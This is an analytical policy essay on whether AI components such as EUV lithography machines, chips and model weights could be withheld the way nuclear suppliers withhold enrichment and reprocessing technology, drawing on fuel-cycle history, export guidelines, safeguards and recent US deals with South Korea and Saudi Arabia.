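# Which advanced AI components could be withheld as enrichment and reprocessing technology is

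## What nuclear suppliers withhold, and four tests for AI components

Countries that export nuclear technology sell reactors and their fuel, but they seldom sell plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel, because those plants can also produce the explosive material for nuclear weapons. Withholding of this kind is narrower than an embargo, because the supplier refuses to transfer one component, or the means of making it, while the rest of the trade continues. Policy researchers now ask whether suppliers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could withhold a component on similar terms, so that most countries would benefit from AI without owning its most sensitive parts.

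The question comes from a broader habit of comparing AI to nuclear technology. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and at least fifty other things, and that the nuclear analogy appears to have prevailed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that explicitly use it. Much of the public discussion concerns inspection. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* recounts that Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for a regulator on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

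A smaller group of proposals concerns supply. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips only if it had a certified system for regulating the most capable AI. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let its parties buy AI chips and chipmaking equipment and bar sales to everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies non-proliferation to chips, research ideas, trained models and the systems built on them. The proposals differ on what to withhold, so it makes sense to consider each component separately.

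Critics reject the comparison altogether. AI Frontiers argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, so different from nuclear technology that policy built on the analogy rests on a conceptual mistake. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, adds that inspectors can track and count bomb material, whereas people can copy, transfer and adapt an AI model. That second objection clearly applies to a computer file, but much less to a machine or a chip. Judging the analogy as a whole also doesn't settle how well it holds for each component.

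### The nuclear fuel cycle

Uranium is about as common as tin, according to the IAEA's *The nuclear fuel cycle*, and the largest producers of its ore are Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia. A mill, usually close to the mine, crushes the ore and treats it chemically to make yellowcake, a powder that is more than 80% uranium. Yellowcake needs much more processing before it can be used in a weapon, and most power stations can't use it as fuel either. Natural uranium is mainly a mix of two isotopes (forms of the element that differ in weight), with 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Most of the fission that heats a reactor happens in uranium-235, and most nuclear power plants need fuel that is 3–5% uranium-235.

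Enrichment makes up the difference. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and an enrichment plant feeds the gas into fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges, which push the heavier isotope towards the wall. One centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so a plant links many together. A fabrication plant then converts the enriched gas into ceramic pellets and packs them into metal tubes. The fuel spends three to six years in the reactor, and the operator replaces a quarter or slightly more of it about once a year.

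The spent fuel that comes out of a reactor is 96% uranium, 1% plutonium and 3% waste, according to the IAEA. The plutonium forms inside the reactor as uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays mixed into hot, intensely radioactive material. Reprocessing dissolves that material and chemically separates the plutonium. Some countries do this to make fresh fuel from the plutonium and the leftover uranium. Others store the spent fuel, first under water and later perhaps in dry casks, and plan to bury it.

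Enrichment and reprocessing are the two steps that yield weapon material. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton calls them the most sensitive nuclear technologies for that reason. Uranium counts as highly enriched when it contains more than 20% uranium-235. A practical warhead needs at least 80%, and weapons usually use about 90%. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as the amount from which someone might make a bomb. Some experts think even a beginner could make one with less.

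Reactor-grade uranium is closer to weapons grade than the percentages suggest. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). For a plant that splits F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work is

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)),

where p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. If the waste retains 0.3% uranium-235, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes a little over 190 SWU, and about two-thirds of that work is over by the time the uranium reaches 4%. A country that enriches only for its power stations therefore owns a plant capable of most of the job.

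Yet a country can run reactors for decades without owning such a plant. Enrichment companies deliver their product to fuel fabricators around the world, and a reactor needs fresh fuel only every 12 to 24 months, according to *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* by ConverDyn, a uranium-conversion company. Relying on foreign suppliers is also inexpensive. Acton puts enrichment at no more than about 5% of the total cost of electricity, and most states have chosen not to reprocess at all. In his 2016 count, 71 states and Taiwan held enough nuclear material for the IAEA to classify them as having significant nuclear activities, but only 15 states operated an enrichment plant, a reprocessing plant or both.

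Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise to keep their nuclear activities peaceful and admit inspectors in return for access to civilian nuclear trade. Exporters rarely sell these states the most sensitive plants. Their common rules, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), call for "a policy of restraint". Most governments read the treaty as allowing these states to build such plants themselves, so withholding them is the suppliers' own decision.

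### Four tests

Four features of enrichment and reprocessing are thought to explain much of why this restraint is workable. Few states have the plants, a newcomer needs years to build one, inspectors can measure what goes on inside, and fuel for a power station differs from fuel for a bomb. Each can serve as a test of an AI component. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives a related list to explain why governments might regulate AI through its hardware: how easily an outsider can detect an input, exclude people from it and quantify it, and how concentrated its supply is. The list has no separate entry for two things that a policy of withholding depends on, the time a refused state needs to catch up and the line between benign and dangerous use.

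The first test counts the firms that can make the component and the governments that must agree for a refusal to hold. The two numbers can differ, because one manufacturer may rely on parts from several countries, or a single government may have authority over a dozen manufacturers. In the nuclear case, fifteen states had the plants in 2016, but fewer owned the designs. The United States and France both enrich uranium with centrifuges from Urenco, a British-Dutch-German consortium, under terms that keep the classified details from the operator.

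Belfield argues that many steps in the AI supply chain have fewer suppliers than nuclear dual-use goods do. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because dual-use goods are industrial items that also have uses outside the nuclear field. Pressure transducers, for example, monitor centrifuge plants but are also used in other factories. To test whether a chipmaking machine resembles an enrichment plant, the better comparison is with enrichment plants themselves, which also have few holders.

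Lead time is the years and money a determined state needs to make a usable equivalent of what it is refused. The equivalent need not match the original, because a state that wants a bomb can put up with inefficient centrifuges. Acton estimates that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even for a state that works from stolen designs. An untried route can cost far more and still fail. The United States spent 27 years and over $2 billion on a programme to enrich uranium with lasers before the company in charge abandoned it in 1999.

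For AI, the measure needs a date because AI components improve every year. Nuclear weapons technology, by contrast, has barely changed in half a century, while more and more states have become able to master it, an argument that Acton takes from the scholar Scott Kemp. A state that takes eight years to copy a chip will have a chip that is eight years out of date, which may be useless against a rival at the frontier but sufficient for some particular harm. Sastry and colleagues expect better hardware and methods to keep lowering the cost of any given AI ability, and they suggest that controls on computing may determine when and for what purpose others get that ability, more than whether they get it.

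The test of inspectability is whether an outsider can find the component, count it, and see what it is doing. Uranium is unusually easy to count because its quantity does not change outside a reactor. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the total in the product and the waste, and a gap between the declared and measured totals is a sign that someone has taken material away. Inspectors work from samples and imperfect instruments, so they can offer only statistical confidence.

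Finding a plant is a different problem from auditing one. Acton regards undeclared facilities, especially small centrifuge plants, as almost certainly the IAEA's biggest technical challenge. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) overstates how easy centrifuge plants are to find when it says that enrichment and reprocessing produce detectable emissions or require large, observable infrastructure, whereas the weapon itself can be built in a small laboratory. An AI component might likewise be easy to count once an inspector is in the building but hard to find beforehand, or easy to find but hard to monitor in operation.

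The test of a clear line between benign and dangerous use also has two parts. The first is whether a country can have the benefit without the component. With enrichment it can, because it can buy fuel on the market, and the bargain probably wouldn't survive otherwise. The second is whether an observer can tell dangerous use from benign. Enrichment levels help with this, since reactor fuel is typically enriched to 3–5% and weapons material to about 90%, though the same centrifuges can produce both. Sastry and colleagues concede that their comparison of AI with uranium is weak here, because enriched uranium has a narrow range of possible uses and a highly capable model has a very wide one. Much of the objection that AI is too general-purpose for the nuclear analogy belongs under this test, and it applies to both parts.

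### How an AI model comes into being

The chain starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. The newest chips depend on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints finer detail. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes every EUV machine. Sastry and colleagues note that the technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop.

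Chipmakers install these machines in fabrication plants. Their most valuable product at present is the AI chip, or accelerator, a processor built for AI calculations. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips but does not manufacture them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in the same package and consists of stacks of memory that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. Two or three companies dominate the HBM market.

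To produce a leading model, developers need thousands or tens of thousands of chips, wired together in a data centre with its own cooling and a very large supply of electricity. Sastry and colleagues write that a data centre of the type that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 is probably larger than 100 megawatts, and cite an estimate that about 140 of that size existed in 2023. The owner may use the chips or rent them out by the hour to customers, who send instructions over a network and never touch the hardware.

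The data centre provides compute. The word can mean computing power in general, or the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a particular model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). By Belfield's figures, GPT-2, released in 2019, took about 2×10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-4, released four years later, took about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time.

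Training uses these operations. The developer chooses a design for a neural network, a mathematical structure with many adjustable values called weights, and gathers text, images or other data. Software runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Further rounds, some using people's ratings of the model's answers, aim to make the model more useful. Doing this well takes know-how, meaning the methods and practical skill of the people who run the process. Some of it appears in published papers, some is in company code, and some has never been written down.

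Training produces a file of weights, which together with fairly ordinary software make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, which is called inference. Inference for all of a model's users generally takes many times the compute used in training, but one user running one copy needs only a small fraction of the training compute. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights private and offer a hosted service, in which the model runs on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company, and customers send requests and receive answers. A customer who rents chips can train its own model, subject to any checks the provider makes, while a customer of a hosted model receives only outputs.

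Sastry and colleagues compare this chain to the nuclear fuel cycle. Data corresponds to uranium, an AI chip to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. If their comparison is extended one step at either end, a lithography machine would correspond to the tools in a centrifuge factory, and a hosted service to electricity from a neighbour's reactor. The comparison doesn't hold for model weights. They can be copied to any number of recipients at almost no cost, without repeating the training run, whereas a kilogram of enriched uranium can go to only one place and the plant has to repeat its work to make another. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to this. Bomb plans have also circulated, but a state that has them still has to make the uranium or plutonium.

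## How well withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology has worked

Nuclear exporters have refused to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants to most countries for about half a century, and most countries still don't have them, partly because of those refusals. But several states got the technology anyway, and others could have built a bomb and chose not to. Knowing how well the refusals worked helps in judging how useful the nuclear precedent is for chips and AI models.

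### What the suppliers' guidelines allow

Paragraphs 6 and 7 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines cover sensitive plants, and paragraph 6 contains the general policy of restraint. In 2011 the group added conditions that a buyer must meet before any member sells it an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or the equipment and technology for one. The buyer must belong to the NPT and comply with it fully, follow the group's export rules, and accept agreed standards of security and safety. The IAEA's secretariat must not have reported it for a serious breach of its inspection agreement. The buyer also needs a treaty-like agreement with the supplier's government that excludes explosive use, keeps inspections in place permanently and restricts resale.

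A separate clause requires the buyer to have a comprehensive agreement that places all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting. The buyer must also have an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. For the time being, a state without the protocol can qualify through a regional accounting system, which suits Argentina and Brazil because they run one together.

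Paragraph 7 adds terms that apply only to enrichment. The supplier should seek a legally binding promise that neither the plant nor any copy of it will produce uranium above 20% uranium-235, and should try to design the plant to prevent this. The supplier should also withhold the design and manufacturing technology so that the buyer cannot replicate the plant.

The guidelines are fairly permissive as written. Every state that meets the conditions in paragraph 6 is eligible for enrichment technology, and the guidelines are not legally binding. But suppliers have sold much less than the guidelines allow. According to Acton, the three Urenco governments have a general policy against selling enrichment technology and have made exceptions for the United States and France, while Russia has a similar policy and made an exception for China. All three customers already had nuclear weapons. The biggest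 exception for reprocessing is the industrial-scale plant that France supplied to Japan, which has no nuclear weapons.

Acton describes three strategies that advanced nuclear states have used for new technology. Under "develop and deny", a state builds the technology and refuses to transfer it, as the United States did with all nuclear technology from 1946 to 1954. Under "develop and disseminate", it sells the technology subject to conditions such as inspection, which has been American policy on ordinary power reactors since the 1950s. Under "desist and discourage", it gives up the technology at home and urges others to do the same. The United States has treated reprocessing this way for most of the time since 1976, when President Ford suspended it.

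Withholding is mostly a policy of "develop and deny", in which the holder keeps the benefits of technology it refuses to others. This requires little sacrifice from the holder but irritates everyone else. Desisting, in which the holder gives up the technology too, avoids the charge of hypocrisy but demands more of the holder, and it persuades only some countries to follow. France, Japan, Russia and Britain all went on reprocessing. Exceptions also create precedents. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2025, the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp recounted that Japan's prime minister personally persuaded President Carter in 1977 to let Japan reprocess, and that an Iranian ambassador had told Kemp several times that Iran wanted only the same treatment as Japan.

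### Few owners, and one source that leaked

Of the fifteen states Acton counted in 2016, nine operated both enrichment and reprocessing plants, five only enriched and one only reprocessed. The total has barely changed since, and no new state is known to have joined the list. Britain closed its last reprocessing plant in 2022 and now only enriches. Iran is harder to classify because Israel and the United States launched a war on it on 28 February 2026, with the destruction of its nuclear programme as one of their aims, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*.

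Far more states can make the parts. Acton cites an estimate that about 110 have some capability to make the non-nuclear components of nuclear facilities. The suppliers' controls also cover components because a buyer could otherwise import a plant from these states piece by piece.

Of the fourteen states that enriched uranium in Acton's count, at least eight used technology from the Urenco consortium. Five were the consortium's three home countries, plus the United States and France, which bought its centrifuges. The other three, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea, use machines based on designs taken illicitly from Urenco. Acton thinks Brazil and India may also use such designs, which would bring the total to ten.

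The best-known theft was by a single well-placed employee, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. The technology then spread to Libya, Iran and North Korea. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives this spread as the reason enrichment became a leading concern in nuclear proliferation. Pakistan was outside the suppliers' group and had accepted none of its rules. Withholding a technology therefore depends on every one of its few holders guarding it well, and a successful thief can become a new supplier with no reason to refuse it to others.

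Governments have also shared the technology deliberately. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig compiled cases of "sensitive nuclear assistance", in which one state helped another build enrichment or reprocessing plants, design a weapon or obtain weapon material. One case is France's help with Israel's reprocessing plant. He found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical support for withholding, but it isn't conclusive, because the states that asked for such help were often the ones that already wanted a bomb. Kroenig also found that governments tended to help states that shared an enemy with them. Agreement among holders is therefore most likely to fail when one of them thinks it would gain strategically from a rival's difficulties.

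### How long a refused state needs

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) challenges the idea that withholding technology keeps a determined state from enriching uranium. Kemp drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or any material that exporters could control. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his study covered 21 programmes, included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and examined the engineering needed to build the machine.

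Kemp, quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), says fourteen countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thinks many or most developing countries could now muster those resources. By his account, technology was a real barrier at first, but it wore away during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary machine tools became good enough to make centrifuges.

In his 2025 lecture, Kemp says that countries took about 24 months on average to go from nothing to a centrifuge ready for use in a plant. The slowest programme on record was Australia's, which took about six years, never employed more than six people, and began with engineers who had no experience in any relevant field. Kemp compares the whole effort to three or four doctoral dissertations.

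The 24 months cover only research and development. A state then has to build the plant, make the uranium gas and run the machines, and a weapon takes much further work. An older, declassified study by the company Union Carbide, summarised by the National Security Archive, covers this longer interval. It estimated that a highly industrialised country such as Sweden would need about five years to make weapon-grade uranium, and that a country such as Brazil would need six and a half years to start producing weapons. A country with little industry would need about eight years and help from an industrialised one. Kemp would presumably consider the third estimate out of date.

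Cost estimates vary similarly widely. In a passage reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), Kemp estimates that a plant able to make one bomb's worth of enriched uranium a year could cost as little as $20 million. Acton's estimate of a few hundred million dollars is more than ten times as high. The two are largely compatible, because Kemp gives a lower bound for a very small plant, while Acton includes the cost of developing the technology and assumes a larger output. Even Acton's figure is small for a government that wants a nuclear weapon, and it would not stop many of the states people worry about.

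The lead time is much longer for a state that wants to sell reactor fuel. Kemp told his students that Japan, one of the world's most advanced industrial countries, built a large enrichment capacity but almost all of it broke down after a while, and that Brazil has had the same trouble. A bomb programme can tolerate machines that fail, but a commercial one has to compete with Urenco and with Russia, which produces centrifuges very cheaply. Refusing to share the technology therefore holds back the peaceful user more than the dangerous one, which is the opposite of what the policy is meant to do. Withholding any AI component will have the same problem if a crude version is good enough to do harm.

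### What refusal still does

Kemp doesn't recommend abolishing the controls. Nextgov reports that he thinks they help limit the spread of higher-performance centrifuges and other routes to the bomb. In his lecture he said that about 2,500 centrifuges could produce material for 20 weapons a year, which works out at roughly 40 SWU per machine. But common estimates for Iran's first model, descended from the stolen Urenco designs, are around 1 SWU. At that rate, producing enough material for one weapon a year takes more than 5,000 machines, which makes a plant harder to hide.

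Withholding technology may also make a state's other weaknesses worse. Kemp accepts this, but attributes the failures of Libya, and possibly Iraq, to their inability to run a research programme. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that every dedicated weapons project begun before about 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten begun later have succeeded, although the technology was older and better known by then.

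Suppliers began to coordinate in the mid-1970s, so the timing of the decline is consistent with export controls having contributed to it. Hymans attributes the decline mainly to bad management by the states concerned, and ten cases are too few to separate the two explanations. The two causes may also work together, because a badly run programme would have less need of good management if it could buy a working plant, which it can't do when suppliers refuse to sell one.

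Denial can expose a programme as well as slow it. A state that can't buy openly has to deal with smugglers, whom intelligence services watch. By Kemp's account, American intelligence learned of Iran's centrifuge programme around 1991, six years after it began, by following people connected with that programme and Pakistan's. The same surveillance found Libya's programme, but only after 16 years, because the Libyans did so little that they rarely gave themselves away. Exposure works best against states that lack the skills to manage alone. Programmes that relied less on foreign suppliers stayed secret longer. American analysts did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after its first plant, and China's went undetected for about 21 years.

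Most countries that could make a bomb have not made one, largely for reasons other than export controls. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but did not go on to build weapons. Kemp says in the MIT News interview that such states value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation, and face no threat serious enough to justify losing them. Demand for weapons also seems to have fallen. Kemp counts about 25 weapons programmes since 1940, or roughly one every three years, but only about one every six years since 1990. He concludes that governments should spend more effort on the reasons states want the bomb and less on the equipment. He seems right about where to put more effort, but export controls are still a modest obstacle, and the existence of a larger one would be an odd reason to remove them.

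### Inspecting a plant and finding one

At a declared enrichment plant, inspectors rely on material accountancy, which compares the uranium that goes in with the uranium that comes out. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) describes three kinds of misuse that inspectors have to detect. The operator may divert some of the declared uranium, feed in undeclared uranium to make extra fuel, or enrich beyond the declared level. Only the first creates a discrepancy in the accounts. To detect the other two, inspectors need to monitor how the plant operates.

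Accounting for nuclear material is harder at large plants. A plant that serves 40 reactors produces about 800 tonnes of fuel-grade uranium a year, and a state could make a bomb from less than a tonne of it, under a tenth of one percent of the output, so small measurement errors matter. Acton lists accountancy at large plants among the IAEA's difficulties. Safeguards deter by raising the chance of exposure, but he stresses that they can't physically prevent anything. People in the field often compare them to burglar alarms.

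Detecting a move toward a bomb helps only if there is time to respond, and centrifuges have shortened that time. Earlier plants, which pushed uranium gas through porous membranes, held so much gas that switching from making reactor fuel to making bomb material took about a year. A centrifuge plant holds very little gas, and Kemp says its operator could make the switch in about a day. He estimates that a large Dutch plant could produce enough material for a first weapon within about a day and a half, so even if inspectors saw everything and reported it to the United Nations, there might be too little time for anyone to do much about it.

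The same technical change explains why small plants are hard to find. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which used membranes, covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and consumed nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. It could make material for about 20 weapons a year. Kemp's 2,500 modern centrifuges have the same capacity, but they fit in a building the size of a school gymnasium, use about as much power as an office block and give off no unusual heat. The gas inside is below atmospheric pressure, so a leak draws air in and releases almost nothing that a detector could pick up.

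The IAEA's original inspection system did not allow for hidden plants. Acton writes that its designers presumably believed making bomb material was too large an operation to hide. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme after the 1991 Gulf War disproved that, and the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places that a state hasn't declared as nuclear sites. By 2014, 118 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 184 members without nuclear weapons had brought the protocol into force. The protocol improves the odds of finding a hidden plant, but inspectors still need some idea of where to look.

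### The same plant for fuel and for bombs

Bomb material is clearly more enriched than reactor fuel, but the plants that make them are nearly identical. The formula for separative work gives the amount of bomb material a fuel plant could produce.

Suppose a large reactor needs 20 tonnes of uranium a year at 4.5%, and the enrichment plant leaves 0.3% in its waste. Natural uranium contains 0.711%. The plant loses no uranium-235, so it needs

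F = 20,000 × (4.5 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 204,400 kg

of natural uranium, and discards about 184,400 kg of it. The function V has the value 2.780 at 4.5%, 5.771 at 0.3% and 4.869 at 0.711%. The work is therefore

20,000 × 2.780 + 184,400 × 5.771 − 204,400 × 4.869 ≈ 125,000 SWU.

The IAEA's 25 kg of uranium-235 is contained in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which takes about 5,400 SWU to produce by the same calculation. A plant just large enough to supply one reactor could instead make enough material for about 23 weapons a year. The figures below assume that the plant runs at full capacity and that reconnecting its machines causes no losses, so the real times would be somewhat longer.

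| Product | Uranium fed in | Work (SWU) | Time at a one-reactor plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's reactor fuel, 20 t at 4.5% | 204 t, natural | 125,000 | 1 year |
| One bomb's worth, 28 kg at 90% | 6.1 t, natural | 5,400 | 16 days |
| One bomb's worth, 28 kg at 90% | 0.65 t, reactor fuel at 4.5% | 1,300 | 4 days |

The last row assumes that the operator starts from finished reactor fuel and accepts waste as rich as natural uranium. Doing so would use about 3% of a year's production. The breakout time, meaning the time between deciding to misuse a permitted plant and having enough material for a first bomb, would then be a matter of days. Kemp's figures for a large Dutch plant, which could supply either 40 reactors or 800 bombs a year, give 20 bombs per reactor, close to the result above.

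Kemp explains that a country cannot have enough enrichment capacity for a power reactor but too little for a bomb, because the reactor needs more. A plant too small to matter for weapons would be useless for electricity. Uranium enriched to 20%, the suppliers' limit, has already been through about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%. The limit therefore serves mainly as a legal boundary that inspectors can check, so that a state has to break a promise visibly before it completes the last tenth.

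Suppliers can tolerate all this because a country can have nuclear electricity without its own enrichment or reprocessing plant. Kemp doubts that this satisfies many buyers. He thinks a government that pays $10 billion for a reactor and still depends on foreigners for fuel has not gained energy security. But he notes that some states that demand enrichment for this reason show little interest in fabricating the fuel as well. The argument may often be a pretext, but it is still legitimate, and two American allies have been making it.

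### South Korea and Saudi Arabia in late 2026

South Korea has asked for years to enrich uranium and reprocess its spent fuel, so that it can reduce its nuclear waste and offer fuel with the reactors it exports. The United States refused until 2025, in line with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* describes as a long-standing policy of both American parties. The White House reversed that position in a November 2025 fact sheet, declaring support for "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea (quoted in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors*, 2025).

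A year later the process had not led there, and South Korea still needed American consent to enrich or reprocess material covered by the two countries' nuclear agreement. Delegations met in June 2026, and South Korea's vice foreign minister tied the subject to a revision of that agreement (The Standard, *US South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*). On 29 October an American official in Seoul said that many issues remained to be worked through (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*). In November the wider follow-up talks on security were on hold, with no second round scheduled (The Korea Times, *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action*, 2026).

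South Korea builds and exports its own reactors, and its engineers could almost certainly develop a centrifuge. The United States mainly withholds permission rather than knowledge. South Korea accepts the restriction because it depends on American nuclear trade and on the alliance, so the restriction would probably last even if every technical secret leaked. It would end if Washington changed its mind, which may already have happened.

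On 22 July 2026 Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year agreement with the United States that would let American companies supply its civil nuclear programme. President Trump, who sent the text to Congress on 24 August, has said that it does not allow enrichment. But it leaves open the possibility that the United States will approve a civilian enrichment programme later, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, which argues against the agreement, describes a route to enrichment below 5% at first, and perhaps up to 20% after further review. In early December the Senate was about to vote on a resolution to block the deal. The agreement would take effect after 14 December unless both houses voted against it, and AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) said it was likely to take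 effect.

The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, renounced both enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, a commitment its supporters call the "gold standard". Kemp points out that the Emirates secured a clause releasing them if another state in the region gets better terms, so allowing Saudi Arabia to enrich could lead to an Emirati enrichment programme too. Successive American governments negotiated with Saudi Arabia for over a decade, and he recalls industry pressing the Biden administration hard for a deal that would allow reactor exports. Russia and South Korea also sell reactors, and this competition gives the United States an incentive to relax its conditions.

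The agreement doesn't require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol either. The suppliers' guidelines require it for any sale of enrichment technology to a state without a regional accounting system. If the United States followed them, it could not authorise such a sale until Saudi Arabia accepted the protocol's wider inspections. The guidelines can still restrict sales in this way, but they are voluntary, so much depends on whether a government is willing to apply them to a friendly state.

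### What the refusal achieved

Many states could enrich uranium but few do, in large part because of cheap fuel, alliances and a general dislike of nuclear weapons. Suppliers also helped by keeping ready-made plants off the market, so a government had to want the technology badly enough to develop or steal it. That removed the option from states with weak research institutions, delayed some others by a few years, and made smuggling one of the better signs of a weapons programme. It also kept large plants with a breakout time of days from becoming a normal part of owning a reactor.

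The nuclear case clearly passes only one of the four tests, the number of holders, and even there the Urenco thefts count against it. It fails on lead time for a competent state that will settle for a crude plant, though a commercially useful one takes much longer. Inspectors can audit a declared plant reasonably well but may miss a hidden one for decades. Benign and dangerous uses require different grades of uranium, but the same machine can switch from making one to the other in a day. The restraint has lasted mainly because a refused country can still buy fuel for its power reactors, and because most refused countries have had more to lose from a quarrel with the suppliers than to gain from a centrifuge.

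## Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines

Fourteen countries have developed centrifuges, but only ASML has built an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine that chipmakers can use in production, and doing so took about two decades. The company sells EUV machines to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. ASML says it has never shipped one to China, although China buys many of its older machines. This is about the closest the AI supply chain comes to the restraint nuclear suppliers show with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

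### How the machine prints a circuit

A lithography machine works somewhat like a slide projector that shrinks the picture. It shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and focuses a smaller image onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive photoresist. Other machines then wash away part of the coating and etch the surface beneath it or add material. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers, and each has to line up with the one below.

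The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. In a single exposure, the narrowest line in a regular pattern of lines and gaps is

k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer, and k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Chipmakers call this immersion lithography, and its limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With the standard machine's NA of 0.33, the limit is about 10 nm.

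Chip generation names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" no longer correspond to any physical measurement. Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* points out that they have been marketing labels for years. A smaller number still means a newer generation with finer features.

No lamp gives off 13.5 nm light at a useful strength, so ASML makes it from tin. A nozzle releases tens of thousands of microscopic droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. A laser hits each droplet twice in flight, first with a weak pulse that flattens it and then with a much stronger one that turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons and emit EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light and directs it to a point called the intermediate focus, where it enters the rest of the machine. Commercial machines now produce more than 600 watts of EUV light, according to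 The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*.

Most materials, including glass and air, absorb EUV light, so the machines send it through a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and even a nearly perfect one reflects only about 70% of the light. The light bounces about eleven times between the intermediate focus and the wafer, including once off the mask, so at most about 2% (0.7¹¹) arrives, and the source has to be powerful to compensate. The mirrors also have to be extremely smooth. According to Heise, if one were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car.

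The wafer lies on a moving stage. As the light sweeps across the mask, the stage moves the wafer in step with it, then shifts to the next position and repeats the process. A production machine processes well over a hundred wafers an hour, and each layer has to align with the one beneath to within a nanometre or two.

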